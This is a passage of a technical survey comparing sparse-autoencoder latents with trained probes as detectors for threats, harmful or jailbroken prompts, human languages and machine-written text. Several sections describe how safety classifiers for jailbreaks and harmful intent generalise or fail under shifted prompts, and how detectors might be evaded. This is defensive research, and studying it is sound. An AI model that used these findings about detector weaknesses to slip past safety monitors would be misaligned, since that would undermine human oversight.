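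### Testing a named feature before use

Suppose someone wants to find threats in private messages using a latent described as "threats of violence". A sensible first test is to estimate its precision by reading a random sample of the real messages it flags at the intended threshold. The sample should cover the whole range of scores above the threshold, because the highest-scoring messages are the most likely to fit the description.

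Measuring recall requires threats collected without using the latent, since the messages it flagged don't include the threats it missed. The threats should vary in length, wording and language. If a language model writes some of them, the user should also check recall on real examples, in case the latent responds to the style of the synthetic ones.

The user should then try hard negatives, such as jokes, song lyrics, news reports and people describing threats they have received. Even if the latent fires on none of n independent passages, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 5% on this kind of text therefore requires about 60 passages with no false alarms.

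The user should also run the same tests on other latents with similar descriptions, because the top search result may detect only a narrow kind of threat. The user can choose the best latent on half of the examples and measure its accuracy on the other half. If people have a reason to evade the detector, someone should also try to write threats that it misses. Lamsiyah and colleagues list such adversarial inputs as one way to find the limits of a description.

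All this takes a few hundred labelled messages, about as many as Tsatsos says a probe needs, so choosing a feature by name saves less labelling than it appears to. The user can also train a probe on the same messages and see which detector works better.

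## Do named features detect better than trained probes?

Although an SAE loses some of the information in a model's activations, its latents could make better detectors than a trained probe. If the SAE has already separated the properties of a text into different latents, a classifier that reads a few relevant ones might need fewer labels than a probe that weighs thousands of activation values. The classifier might also be less likely to learn shortcuts.

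*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no tasks. They ranged from easy ones, such as recognising whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room", to hard ones, such as judging whether a headline had appeared on the front page. For each text, the researchers recorded the last token's activation in one layer of Gemma 2 9B. They trained five kinds of baseline classifier on these activations: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks.

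They compared the baselines with SAE probes, which read latents instead of raw activations. To build each one, they ranked the latents by the difference in mean value between positive and negative examples, kept the top 16 or 128, and fitted a logistic regression to them. They used public dictionaries with between about 16,000 and a million latents.

An SAE probe uses labels both to choose its latents and to weight them. A detector made from a single latent, picked by its description, uses labels for neither, so it would probably do worse than the SAE probes in this study.

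### Adding SAE probes to the toolkit

Kantamneni and colleagues imitated a practitioner who trains several classifiers, picks the one with the highest AUROC on validation data, and then uses it on new data. They did this with the five baselines alone and again with SAE probes added. The change in test AUROC is the benefit of having SAE probes available. It can be negative, as in this invented example:

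| Method | Validation AUROC | Test AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| SAE probe | 0.91 | 0.87 |

When the SAE probe is available, the practitioner picks it over logistic regression and gets 0.87 instead of 0.89.

The researchers expected little benefit with plentiful, balanced data, so they also tried four harder conditions.

| Condition | Range tested | Result for SAE probes |
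|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | up to 1,024 examples | picked in 14 of 113 tasks, slight average loss |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 examples | no average gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positives | no average gain |
| Label noise | up to 50% of labels flipped | worse than logistic regression on average |
| Covariate shift | 8 tasks with altered test texts | often worse than logistic regression |

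In the last two conditions, the validation data would not have represented the test data well, so the researchers compared logistic regression directly with one SAE probe.

A practitioner choosing by validation score would have picked SAE probes in up to 40 tasks under some conditions. With very few examples, this is weak evidence that SAE probes are better, because several methods often had perfect validation scores and the researchers broke ties in favour of SAE probes.

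The procedure may have put SAE probes at a slight disadvantage, because adding several of them at once makes it more likely that one does well on the validation data by luck. However, logistic regression also scored higher when the researchers compared average test scores directly. They also used the layer where the baselines did best, although a property might be easier to read from a few latents in another layer.

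The result was similar for Llama 3.1 8B, on which the researchers repeated every condition except covariate shift. SAE probes did noticeably better on a few tasks but no better on average. Across eight SAE designs tested on Gemma 2 2B, the newer ones made slightly better probes, but the trend was not statistically significant.

These tests don't cover the most extreme scarcity of positive examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim point out that earlier studies reduced both classes equally or went no lower than 5% positives, whereas someone monitoring a model for rare misbehaviour might have three positives and thousands of negatives. They included SAE probes in their own experiments under such conditions, but their main results average over several kinds of probe and so don't show whether latents help.

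Individual latents can also be excellent detectors even when the average is low. One latent described as responding to living rooms had an AUROC of 0.999 on the "living room" task, and one for basketball scored 0.943 at picking out basketball players by name. But logistic regression on raw activations scored 1.000 on the "living room" task, so the latent was no improvement over a trained probe there.

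### The "living room" latent on French text

For the covariate-shift test, Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers on ordinary data and tested them on altered texts. For some tasks they translated the texts, and for others they changed the spelling of names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters.

In the "living room" task, where the test texts were in French, the latent's AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.64. It doesn't fire at all on the French for "living room". A latent described as responding to laboratory equipment scored 0.65 on the same texts. The living-room latent's description was accurate for English, but the latent tracked the English phrase more than the idea of a living room.

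The researchers also tested whether irrelevant latents made the SAE probes fail. They asked OpenAI's o1 to rank eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were to the task, then removed the lowest-ranked ones. Going from eight latents to one raised AUROC on the altered texts by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another, but one latent was not enough in a third. These gains were much smaller than the losses caused by the shift, so the main problem seems to be that the relevant latents didn't generalize to the altered texts.

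This evidence is more limited than the results for ordinary data. It covers only eight tasks and one dictionary, chosen because its latents had descriptions. That dictionary had fewer active latents per token than the dictionaries in the other tests, and sparser dictionaries generally made worse probes.

### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a distribution shift that matters more for safety. They trained detectors of harmful intent on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, using 4,046 prompts. Some harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, and some harmless ones contained a harmful request but asked only for something innocuous, such as its word count. The shifted test set had 3,850 prompts from other sources, with different jailbreaks and innocuous instructions.

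A linear probe was nearly perfect on both familiar and shifted prompts. The best single latent didn't fit the training data well. Classifiers with about 20 latents fit it and worked on similar prompts, but they were clearly worse than the linear probe on shifted ones. The researchers had expected these classifiers to do better than the probe on shifted prompts, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful latents should be less able to learn shortcuts.

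One possible reason the SAE did worse than the linear probe was that its dictionary had learned from ordinary text, not from the model's chat responses. Further training on chat data helped, but closed only about half the gap. Another possible reason was that the SAE's reconstruction lost information. A linear probe trained on the reconstructed activations did worse than one trained on the originals, so the SAE had discarded some of what the probe needed.

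The linear probe's success is surprising because the shifted set included harmless prompts that sound harmful, and Tsatsos's probes wrongly flagged many similar prompts. The DeepMind team had about ten times as many training prompts, including harmless ones designed to look harmful, which may explain the difference.

The team concluded that SAEs were unlikely to be a major advance. It deprioritised fundamental SAE research partly because of these results and failures on other tasks, such as removing knowledge from models.

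### Positive results and weak baselines

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) reached a much more favourable conclusion in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*. They used public dictionaries for three Gemma 2 models to detect jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic text. For each passage, they summed each latent's values over all the tokens, set the total to 1 if it exceeded 1 and to 0 otherwise, and fitted a logistic regression to all the latents. These classifiers reached macro F1 scores (F1 averaged over the classes) above 0.8 and beat both a classifier based on word counts and a probe on raw activations.

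However, the probe on raw activations used only the last token, while the SAE classifier used every token. The SAE classifier could therefore have outperformed the probe because it pooled across tokens, even if latents have no advantage over raw activations.

Kantamneni and colleagues measured how much such a difference can matter on 60 of their tasks. When SAE probes and raw-activation probes both used only the last token, the SAE probes won 2.2% of the time. When the SAE probes used each latent's maximum over all tokens, their win rate rose to 19.6%. The researchers then added a raw-activation probe with attention pooling and selected between pooled and last-token versions for both kinds of probe. The SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. They suspect that a weak baseline also contributed to the slight advantage for latents in Anthropic's 2024 classifier study.

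In their survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues compare the positive and negative results. They conclude that the choice of baseline clearly matters, but pooling alone can't explain the disagreement because both studies tested it. To find out what else contributes, researchers would have to run both studies with the same model, data, latent-selection method and classifier.

The conversion to zeros and ones is one possible factor. Kantamneni and colleagues found that it made their SAE probes worse, but they took each latent's maximum over the tokens and used 128 latents, whereas the original method, from Gallifant and colleagues, summed the values and used the whole dictionary. If a latent has a value of 0.3 on each of ten tokens, its sum is 3, which becomes 1, but its maximum is 0.3, which becomes 0. Summing can therefore preserve weak signals that are spread over a passage and would be lost by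 taking the maximum.

Gallifant and colleagues showed that latents from a whole passage can beat a single token's activation, which is a much weaker claim than saying that latents beat raw activations. A more informative experiment would compare their classifier with an attention-pooled probe on raw activations, using the same safety datasets.

### Newer comparisons of single latents

A dictionary's main appeal is that a single latent might be enough to detect a concept. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, tested whether training an SAE produces better single detectors than directions already available in the model. They took the existing directions from the readout, the matrix that turns a model's final activations into scores for the next token. Decomposing this matrix gives perpendicular directions, and an activation's projection onto each one is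 a raw coordinate.

The tests covered three language models with fewer than a billion parameters and three datasets, on emotions, news topics and film reviews. For each class, the researchers used 600 labelled texts to select the best raw coordinate and the best SAE latent, then scored both on 1,200 other texts. The raw coordinates had a higher average AUROC in all 18 settings, by 0.0002 to 0.1838.

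The 18 settings are not fully independent, because they are nine pairs of model and dataset, each tested at two levels of sparsity. The SAEs were also tiny compared with public ones, with 1,024 latents trained on 2,400 texts per dataset. Gao and colleagues had used much larger dictionaries and found the reverse, that latents did better than single entries of the residual stream. The new result is a good reason to include raw coordinates as a baseline, but weak evidence that they would beat the latents in a large dictionary.

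A particle physics study shows that one SAE can contain a good detector for one property and none for another. Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, studied PolarBERT, a transformer trained on light pulses from the IceCube neutrino detector in Antarctica. The model summarises each event in 256 numbers and uses them to estimate the direction the neutrino came from. The researchers trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on these summaries.

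One latent responds to bright events that have little of the activity associated with noise. It separated these events from dim, noisier ones with an AUROC of 0.911. In the strictest comparison, which matched events on properties such as total light and number of pulses, the AUROC was 0.79. A similar latent appeared in all four dictionaries trained from different starting points, and it met the full criteria in three.

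No single latent met the criteria for predicting the error in the model's direction estimate, but a linear probe on the 256 numbers predicted it with an AUROC of 0.925. The SAE explained about 99.4% of the variance in the summaries, so the information was probably spread over many latents rather than missing. The comparison is somewhat uneven, since a latent had to pass the matched tests as well as score highly on new events. Still, it illustrates a common problem with ready-made detectors, which is that the property a user cares about may combine things that the dictionary lists separately.

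### Would a perfect dictionary do better?

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, thinks DeepMind's experiment was a poor test of SAEs. Marks argues that even a dictionary that perfectly separated a model's concepts might not produce classifiers that generalise better than ordinary probes. In Marks's view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, and there was never a very strong reason to expect that they would.

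Marks would prefer tests in which people decide which latents a classifier may use, based on their understanding of those latents. Suppose a classifier predicts people's professions from short biographies but relies partly on gender. Someone could remove the gender latents without needing labelled examples that separate gender from profession. Marks and colleagues had already done this successfully, though Marks acknowledges that deleting gendered words also works well on that task. Kantamneni and colleagues tried a rough version of the same idea, with o1 instead of a person choosing which latents to remove, and the benefits were small.

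A member of the DeepMind team replied that a slightly lower score would have been acceptable, but that a large gap suggests the SAEs didn't learn the right concepts. Either harmful intent isn't a single concept for the model, or the SAEs didn't learn it.

Synthetic data can distinguish between these explanations, because researchers know which features are present. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), logistic regression probes detected 4,096 known features with an average F1 of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. The targets were the features used to generate the data, so at least in this setting, SAEs are less accurate because they recover the features imperfectly, not because human concepts differ from the model's own.

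The probes had a big advantage in this test because they learned from well over a million labelled activations. A user with 200 labels wouldn't get the same result. The experiment shows the limits of current SAEs, not of a perfect one, so it doesn't refute Marks.

### Shifts, inspection and labels

In some cases, SAE latents seem to handle unfamiliar data better than raw activations. Anthropic's 2024 study found an advantage on translated and encoded prompts, and the Japanese company Rakuten has used SAE-based probes to find personal information in messages. Gallifant and colleagues found that SAE-based toxicity classifiers trained on English still worked in other languages, though they scored moderately lower than classifiers trained on those languages. This shows that latents can carry over to another language, but not that they do so better than raw activations.

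Most direct comparisons suggest the opposite. Ordinary probes did better on DeepMind's new jailbreaks and often did better on the altered texts in Kantamneni and colleagues' study. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a study of malicious-prompt classifiers, also reports that SAE latents are susceptible to shortcuts in datasets. Latents may do better under some shifts, but a user can't assume that a new shift will be one of them.

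There is better evidence that SAE probes are easier to inspect. While preparing their data, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best latents for separating harmless from harmful prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless prompts included questions. They corrected this before training the final probes, so the linear probe's excellent results are partly due to the SAE.

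Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human and AI-written text. A latent that fires mostly on punctuation separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.82, because the AI-written texts more often ended in a full stop. The researchers later found the same flaw without an SAE, by running the logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and checking where it scored highest. SAEs are therefore convenient but not essential for finding such flaws. However, an SAE's dictionary lists several candidate shortcuts separately, while a probe's highest-scoring texts may reveal only the main one.

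Latents can also help when people have made systematic labelling mistakes. Kantamneni and colleagues checked the labels in CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, against the majority vote of three language models. The vote differed from about 25% of the labels. On those sentences, a single latent that fires on ungrammatical text matched the vote more often than logistic regression trained on the original labels. A probe can learn a consistent mistake from its training labels, which don't affect how a latent responds. Latents didn't have this advantage in the label-noise test, perhaps because random errors are harder for a probe to learn.

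Training an SAE's dictionary needs no labels, but all these experiments used labels to choose the latents or fit a classifier to them. Someone who chose latents by description alone would probably have missed the best ones for identifying places in Italy and the United Kingdom. The Italy latent had an AUROC of 0.989, but its automated description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". The United Kingdom latent had an AUROC of 0.978, and its description mentioned professional roles, locations and organisations.

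## Identifying human languages

Language is a convenient property for testing whether a model's features can replace a purpose-built detector. Most texts have one undisputed language, labelled examples are plentiful, and small classifiers already identify languages accurately. The accuracy of these classifiers also makes the test hard. Spelling indicates a text's language much more directly than its intent or tone, so a feature that is less accurate than a small classifier here might still be more accurate on a subtler property.

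### The conventional classifiers

fastText learns a vector for each word and for short runs of characters. It averages the vectors of a text and passes the result to a linear classifier. Character runs such as "ção" or "sch" can reveal the language of a word that never appeared in the training data. According to *OpenLID-v3* (2026), classifiers of this kind have become the de facto standard for processing very large text collections. Two common ones are OpenLID, which covers about 190 languages, and GlotLID, which covers nearly 1,900 by the count in *CommonLID* (2026).

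For rare languages, the false-positive rate matters more than overall accuracy. *What Language is This?* (2026) compares fastText with UniLID, a newer method built on a tokenizer, after training both on the same data. On the largest test set, the false-positive rate was 0.00271% for fastText and 0.00202% for UniLID. In a web crawl of a billion lines, with 10,000 in a rare language, fastText would mislabel about 27,100 lines as that language at these rates, and UniLID about 20,200. Even if both methods also found all 10,000 correct lines, most of the lines each labeled as the rare language would be in other languages.

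### Activation-probability entropy

To build a language detector from a model's features, one first has to find features that fire in one language and rarely in others. Activation-probability entropy measures this. Run text in each language through the model and record p₁ to pₙ, the share of tokens in each language on which the feature fires. Then divide each share by their sum and take the entropy:

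qₖ = pₖ / (p₁ + … + pₙ)

H = −(q₁ ln q₁ + … + qₙ ln qₙ)

Suppose a feature fires on 60% of French tokens, 3% of Spanish tokens and 3% of German tokens. Dividing each share by their sum, 0.66, gives 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045, which have an entropy of about 0.37. A feature that fires equally often in all three languages has an entropy of ln 3, or about 1.10. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of languages, which is 1.4 for the first feature and 3 for the second.

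Because the rates are normalised, entropy does not depend on how often a feature fires overall. A feature with rates of 0.6%, 0.03% and 0.03% also has an entropy of 0.37, but it would not fire on most French sentences.

Tianyi Tang and colleagues introduced the measure for neurons in 2024 and kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy. Andrylie and colleagues adapted it to SAE latents, called the result SAE-LAPE, and added filters to remove rarely active latents. A latent must fire on more than 10% of the tokens and in at least 98% of the texts in some language. It counts as specific to that language if its firing rate in every other language is less than half as high.

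The last rule is fairly loose when there are many languages. One of the latents selected for Turkish fires on 64% of Turkish tokens but has an entropy of 2.10, which is what it would have if it fired equally often in about eight languages. Its strongest activations are on verb endings in Romance languages such as Italian. Most of the selected latents had low entropy, but checking entropy as well as applying the filters would help a user avoid latents that fire in several languages.

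### Latents, neurons and fastText on 15 languages

Andrylie and colleagues applied SAE-LAPE to Llama 3.2 1B, using public dictionaries for all 16 layers and 1,000 to 3,000 texts per language. Of about two million latents, 540 were specific to a single language out of the 15 tested, and most of these were in the middle and late layers. Another 503 were specific to a group of languages, and those shared by nine or more languages were mostly in the early and middle layers.

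Their classifier picks the language whose latents fire most often across all tokens and layers, so it needs no further training. The researchers tested it on WiLI-2018, a set of short passages from Wikipedia. They also built a version that uses neurons selected with the original entropy method. The table gives F1 scores for five of the languages in Llama and the average over all 15 in two Gemma models.

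| Model and language | Latents | Neurons | fastText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, Bulgarian | 0.978 | 0.415 | 0.982 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, English | 0.902 | 0.000 | 0.918 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, French | 0.981 | 0.977 | 0.989 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, German | 0.958 | 0.972 | 0.974 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Hindi | 0.987 | 0.656 | 0.989 |
| Gemma 2 2B, average | 0.906 | 0.873 | 0.983 |
| Gemma 2 9B, average | 0.897 | 0.905 | 0.983 |

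In Llama, the latents identify languages nearly as well as fastText, but the neurons fail badly on some languages. In Gemma 2 9B, the neurons do slightly better than the latents. The neuron classifier may also have been weaker than necessary, because it counted any value above zero as firing.

The test probably favours fastText somewhat. *DIVERS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of language identification on varied and mixed-language text, describes the standard fastText model as trained mainly on Wikipedia, which is also the source of WiLI-2018. The set of languages is also easy for any method. Hindi, Thai, Korean, Japanese and Chinese each have a distinctive writing system, so a program could identify them from the characters alone.

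### Why Gemma's latents mistook English for Turkish

With Gemma 2 9B, the latent classifier recognised none of the English texts. It found every Turkish text, but more than half of the texts it labelled Turkish were in other languages. The precision and recall figures imply that these wrong Turkish labels made up about 90% of its errors, and that most of the English texts received one. On the other 13 languages, its average F1 was 0.985, compared with 0.987 for fastText, so labelling English as Turkish accounts for almost all of the overall gap between the two classifiers.

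Andrylie and colleagues suggest that the classifier favours languages with more latents. English had the fewest latents of the 15 languages in both Gemma models. Suppose English has 5 latents that each fire on 60% of English tokens, and Turkish has 40 that each fire on 10% of those same tokens. An English text then averages 3 English firings and 4 Turkish firings per token, so the classifier labels it Turkish.

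The type of SAE can make this worse. The Llama SAEs use TopK, which allows only 32 active latents per token and so often sets weak activations to zero. The Gemma SAEs use JumpReLU, which has no such limit.

The researchers also suggest that Gemma and its dictionaries may handle Turkish poorly because they were trained mainly on English. This explanation of the Turkish errors is less convincing, because the latents found all the Turkish texts. The same model's neurons reached an F1 of 0.976 on Turkish, so the model clearly encoded the information needed to identify it. The counting rule seems a more likely cause. Dividing each language's count by its number of latents would give 0.6 for English and 0.1 for Turkish in the example above. A classifier trained to weight the latents could also correct the bias, but it would need labels.

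English has few latents even though it dominates the training data. In Llama too, the five main languages in the dictionaries' training data, led by English at 74%, had fewer language-specific latents than the others. This is probably because a dictionary trained on plenty of English splits it into finer properties. In Llama's last layer, for example, one latent responds to conversational English and another to formal or factual English. Latents narrower than these would not fire in the required 98% of English texts.

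### Descriptions of the language latents

Someone who searched for these latents by description would miss many of them. Andrylie and colleagues had GPT-4.1 describe each of the 540 latents from its 40 strongest examples, then ran a detection test of each description on 50 texts that activated the latent and 50 that didn't. The descriptions had an average accuracy of 0.74, with a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.62. Accuracy ranged from 0.59 for English latents to 0.86 for German ones. Describing and scoring all the latents cost about $50.

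The low recall comes from describing latents by only their strongest activations. One latent fires on 82% of Thai tokens and in nearly every Thai text, which makes it a promising Thai detector. However, its strongest activations are on the word for Thailand in languages such as Italian and German, so its description mentions only the country's name and covers 8% of the texts that activate it. A user looking for a Thai detector would probably skip this latent, and a user who chose it to find mentions of Thailand would get almost every Thai text.

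Firing rates are therefore a better guide than descriptions for identifying languages. Measuring them requires text whose language is known, but such text is easy to get.

### Selecting latents from 100 sentences

Deng and colleagues ranked latents by mean activation instead of firing rate. They used 100 sentences with translations in 10 languages, so differences in topic could not explain the ranking. For most languages, one latent scored far higher than the rest. A detector that uses only that latent is simpler than one that counts over dozens.

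*LangFIR* (Wong, Sajjad and Siddique, 2026) selects latents using text in only one language. The researchers ran 100 sentences in the target language through the model, along with sequences of random tokens of similar length. They kept the latents that fired in every sentence and removed those that also fired in every random sequence. The removed latents tend to respond to features such as punctuation and spacing, which occur in any language. In Llama 3.1 8B, this usually left fewer than five latents per language in a layer. SAE-LAPE's 540 latents work out to a similar number, about two per language in each layer.

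Comparing Portuguese sentences with random tokens doesn't show that a latent is specific to Portuguese. A latent for news writing, or for Romance languages in general, could fire on every Portuguese sentence and not on random tokens. Wong and colleagues checked for this by running the top latents on English, Portuguese, German, Polish and Chinese, and each non-English latent was nearly silent outside its own language. But they didn't test Spanish, so the results don't show whether the Portuguese latent distinguishes the two languages.

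Both groups also removed the selected directions from the model while it processed text. This made predictions much worse in the target language but had far less effect on others, which is good evidence that the latents track language and not just the topics of the sample texts. English was an exception in Wong and colleagues' experiment, where removing its latents changed almost nothing. They suggest that information about English is spread over many latents that also represent general concepts. A probe may therefore work better for detecting English.

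### Mixed-language text

Andrylie and colleagues describe a German sentence about the chess player Olga Girja that the Llama classifier labelled as Russian. The sentence gives her name in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. The classifier used 26 latents for Russian and only 13 for German, and one of the Russian latents had passed the filters even though it fired on names in either alphabet. Its description refers to proper nouns and technical terms, and a judge using that description predicted its activations with only 51% accuracy.

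Adding up the firings also hid where in the sentence they occurred. Several Russian latents fired mainly on the Cyrillic part of the sentence, so the token-by-token activations show roughly where the Russian is. Latents could therefore find a foreign phrase inside a text without a separate classifier for each word.

But the surrounding text can distort these readings. Deng and colleagues had GPT-4o write short sentences ending in a noun, then replaced the noun with its translation. In Gemma 2 2B, a Spanish beginning made the Spanish latent activate more strongly on French and Korean nouns, and made the latents for the nouns' own languages activate less. The effect was larger in deeper layers, and larger for French than for Korean. This makes sense for a model that predicts the next word, because a French noun in a Spanish sentence will probably be followed by more Spanish. Someone searching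 Spanish text for French words would want to use earlier layers, where the noun keeps more of its own signal. The experiment used only five sentences per language, so it doesn't show how accurate such a search would be.

### Short strings

Counting works well on paragraphs because a latent has many chances to fire. If its firings were independent, a French latent that fires on 60% of French tokens would miss all ten tokens in a ten-token French passage only about 0.01% of the time. Firings in real text are not independent, however. For example, the latent might not fire at all on a list of names.

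Deng and colleagues provide some evidence that latents could identify the language of very short texts. French and Korean nouns on their own strongly activated the latent for their own language and barely activated the Spanish latent. These are average activations over a few nouns, though, and don't measure error rates on search queries or chat messages. The 98% filter in SAE-LAPE doesn't measure them either, because it only checks that a latent fires somewhere in a longer text.

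### Close relatives

Conventional classifiers still struggle with similar languages. *CHALIS* (2026) tests fastText, OpenLID, GlotLID and Google's GCLD3 on pairs such as Czech and Slovak, and reports scores below the systems' usual performance, even though the languages have plenty of training data. The dataset also includes sentences that are valid in both languages of a pair. OpenLID and GlotLID labelled more than 90% of the shared Czech and Slovak sentences as Czech. All four systems give exactly one label per sentence, so they cannot mark a sentence as valid in both languages.

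Latents could avoid this restriction, because a Czech latent and a Slovak latent can both fire on the same sentence. However, a small classifier trained to give each language a separate yes or no could do the same without a large model. The latents would also have to distinguish the two languages. The 15 languages in the SAE-LAPE study include Spanish and Portuguese but no pair as close as Czech and Slovak. In some layers of Gemma 2 2B, French and Spanish share a high-ranking latent, which suggests that related languages could be hard to tell apart.

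### Transliteration and rare languages

Hindi is harder to identify in Latin letters than in Devanagari, because few latents respond to both. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend comparing the same content in both scripts before concluding that a latent tracks a language. The simplest fix is to select latents using text in each script and combine them. A character-based classifier also needs training on both scripts, since it learns little about romanised Hindi from Devanagari. *CHALIS* includes transliterated and misspelled text, so researchers could test latents and conventional systems on the same examples.

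Language coverage is a bigger obstacle, because a model can only have useful features for languages it has learned something about. Llama 3.2 officially supports eight languages. It also had good features for Bulgarian, which is not one of them, and the dictionaries found those features despite training mostly on English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. But Bulgarian is a well-documented national language. Most of GlotLID's languages have far less text online, and the latent studies tested none of the truly rare ones. LangFIR would make testing them fairly easy, since 100 sentences are enough to search for a latent.

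A fair test would also need many more texts. WiLI-2018 has 500 test texts per language, so each of the 15 detectors was tested on about 7,000 texts in other languages. Even if a detector had no false positives, this test could only show that its false positive rate is below about 0.04%, which is roughly 20 times UniLID's rate.

### What a model's features would have to add

For labelling whole documents in major languages, the latents offer little advantage over fastText, which uses far less compute. Tracing a label to particular latents and tokens helps investigate errors, such as the German sentence labelled Russian, but doesn't prevent them.

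Model features are more promising where context helps. A large model may be able to use the rest of a conversation to identify an ambiguous two-word reply as Portuguese, while a classifier given only the reply lacks that evidence. To show that this works, researchers would need to compare latents, neurons and a trained probe on the same activations, and give fastText the surrounding text too. The SAE-LAPE study didn't include a trained probe, so it can't show how much of the remaining gap to fastText comes from the model and how much from the way the latents are selected and counted.

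## Recognising prose style and machine-written text

Spelling is usually enough to identify a text's language, but style is harder to identify, and people disagree about labels such as "formal" or "wordy". Machine-written text is a convenient test case because researchers can generate it themselves and so know which texts a machine wrote. A detector might respond to a way of writing, or only to habits that happen to accompany it in one dataset, such as double line breaks. If it relies on those habits, it may fail when the prompt or genre changes, or wrongly flag a person's essay.

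### Latents that separate human from machine text

In *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kuznetsov, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025) used the public Gemma Scope dictionaries to search Gemma 2 2B for useful latents. Their main dataset, from a competition at the COLING 2025 conference, combines human texts with the output of dozens of models, from early ones such as T0 to GPT-4o and Llama 3.

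For each text, they summed each latent's values over all the tokens and trained XGBoost, a classifier made of many decision trees, on the sums. This classifier did better than one trained on the average raw activations, on both familiar and unfamiliar parts of the dataset. However, sums, unlike averages, grow with the length of the text, so some of the latents' advantage may come from length.

The researchers then tested individual latents as detectors by applying a threshold to each one's activation. In layer 16, latents 3608 and 4645 worked across many domains and generators, including GPT-3.5 and later models. Latent 8264 was nearly perfect on text from GPT-3.5 and its successors. Latents 3608 and 4645 did worse than chance on text from older models such as Flan-T5 and T0. The researchers attributed this to differences between generations of models, but T5- and T0-based models also wrote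 much shorter texts, which would lower any activations summed over tokens.

The dataset has other quirks that a detector could exploit. Many of the human texts have a space before each comma, probably because of how they were processed, and GPT-4o used double line breaks in almost every text. Kuznetsov and colleagues listed the latents most sensitive to length and odd punctuation. The list includes latent 8689, one of the best for detecting GPT models, but not 3608 or 4645. They listed only latents that ranked in the top ten in every domain they checked, so they could have missed latents that such quirks affect less strongly.

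### "Mathematical expressions" and "diabetes"

Someone searching Neuronpedia for a detector of machine-written text would not have found either of the two general latents, because its description of 3608 referred to tokens in mathematical expressions and its description of 4645 referred to keywords about diabetes.

To interpret the latents, Kuznetsov and colleagues read the texts with the highest scores. They also added each latent's direction to the model's activations while it wrote, then had GPT-4o describe how the writing changed. Strengthening latent 3608 produced long sentences with many clauses, and weakening it produced short, choppy ones. Strengthening latent 4645 made the model state speculative claims as facts.

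The public description of latent 3608 is more accurate than this suggests. The researchers interpret the latent as responding to numbers, brackets and symbols that would be normal in scientific writing but are out of place in the text. One top-scoring example is a list of tips that degenerates into counting up to 90. The "sentence complexity" interpretation describes the latent's effect on the model's writing, not what activates it. For 4645, the researchers found long, lively stories made of stock phrases, which have little to do with diabetes.

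The mismatch may also come from pooling. A latent's strongest activations may not be typical, as with the Thai latent whose description mentioned only the country's name. A sum over a whole document also counts weak activations on hundreds of ordinary tokens.

### A detector built from described latents

Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that the earlier study didn't measure the accuracy of its descriptions. Their detector takes the maximum activation over the text of each latent in four layers of Gemma 2 2B. It discards latents whose activation a language model can't predict well from the description (a correlation of 0.7 or less). A logistic regression combines the rest, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. About 40 to 110 latents contribute to a typical decision, few enough for a person to read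 all their descriptions.

They built three versions. The first uses Gemma and its public dictionaries unchanged. The second trains the dictionaries further on the COLING texts, and the third also fine-tunes Gemma to detect machine-written text. The table compares them with an ordinary fine-tuned Gemma; Binoculars, a standard detector that needs no training examples; and gram2vec, a set of more than 930 countable features such as punctuation marks and parts of speech. RAID is a separate benchmark of machine-written text.

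| Detector | AUROC, familiar COLING texts | AUROC, COLING test set | AUROC, RAID | Recall at 5% false positives, COLING test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Gemma | 0.998 | 0.856 | 0.936 | 53% |
| Binoculars | 0.758 | 0.867 | 0.850 | 60% |
| gram2vec | 0.819 | 0.777 | 0.775 | 34% |
| Latents, public dictionaries | 0.952 | 0.882 | 0.930 | 61% |
| Latents, dictionaries trained further | 0.969 | 0.953 | 0.945 | 89% |
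| Latents, fine-tuned Gemma | 0.992 | 0.824 | 0.920 | 49% |

Fine-tuning Gemma gave the best results on familiar texts, but much of the advantage disappeared on new ones, and latents from the fine-tuned model had the same weakness. Performance on new texts fell less with latents from the original Gemma. This is one of the stronger results for SAE-based detectors, but the latents weren't compared with an ordinary probe on the original Gemma's raw activations, so the advantage could come from leaving the model unchanged rather than from using latents. Dugan and colleagues also caution that sources such as Wikipedia and arXiv appear in both the training and test collections, so the new texts are still partly familiar.

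### What an auditor can see

For each decision, the detector's interface lists the latents that contributed most, with their descriptions, contributions to the score, and how often each appears in human-written and machine-written training texts. It also highlights the tokens on which each latent fires.

Dugan and colleagues used this information to investigate a suspicious result. On reviews of machine-learning papers, all their trained detectors were almost perfect, including the one that used only gram2vec's countable features. These are some of the latents behind the decisions of the version built on fine-tuned Gemma:

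| Description (shortened) | Human reviews | Machine-written reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Double colons after a bold section heading | 11 | 54,293 |
| The word "potential" | 15,012 | 92,929 |
| "I" at the start of a sentence | 78,205 | 10,209 |
| "Seem" or "seems" when giving an opinion | 59,993 | 1,133 |
| "See" when pointing to another part of the review | 42,744 | 755 |

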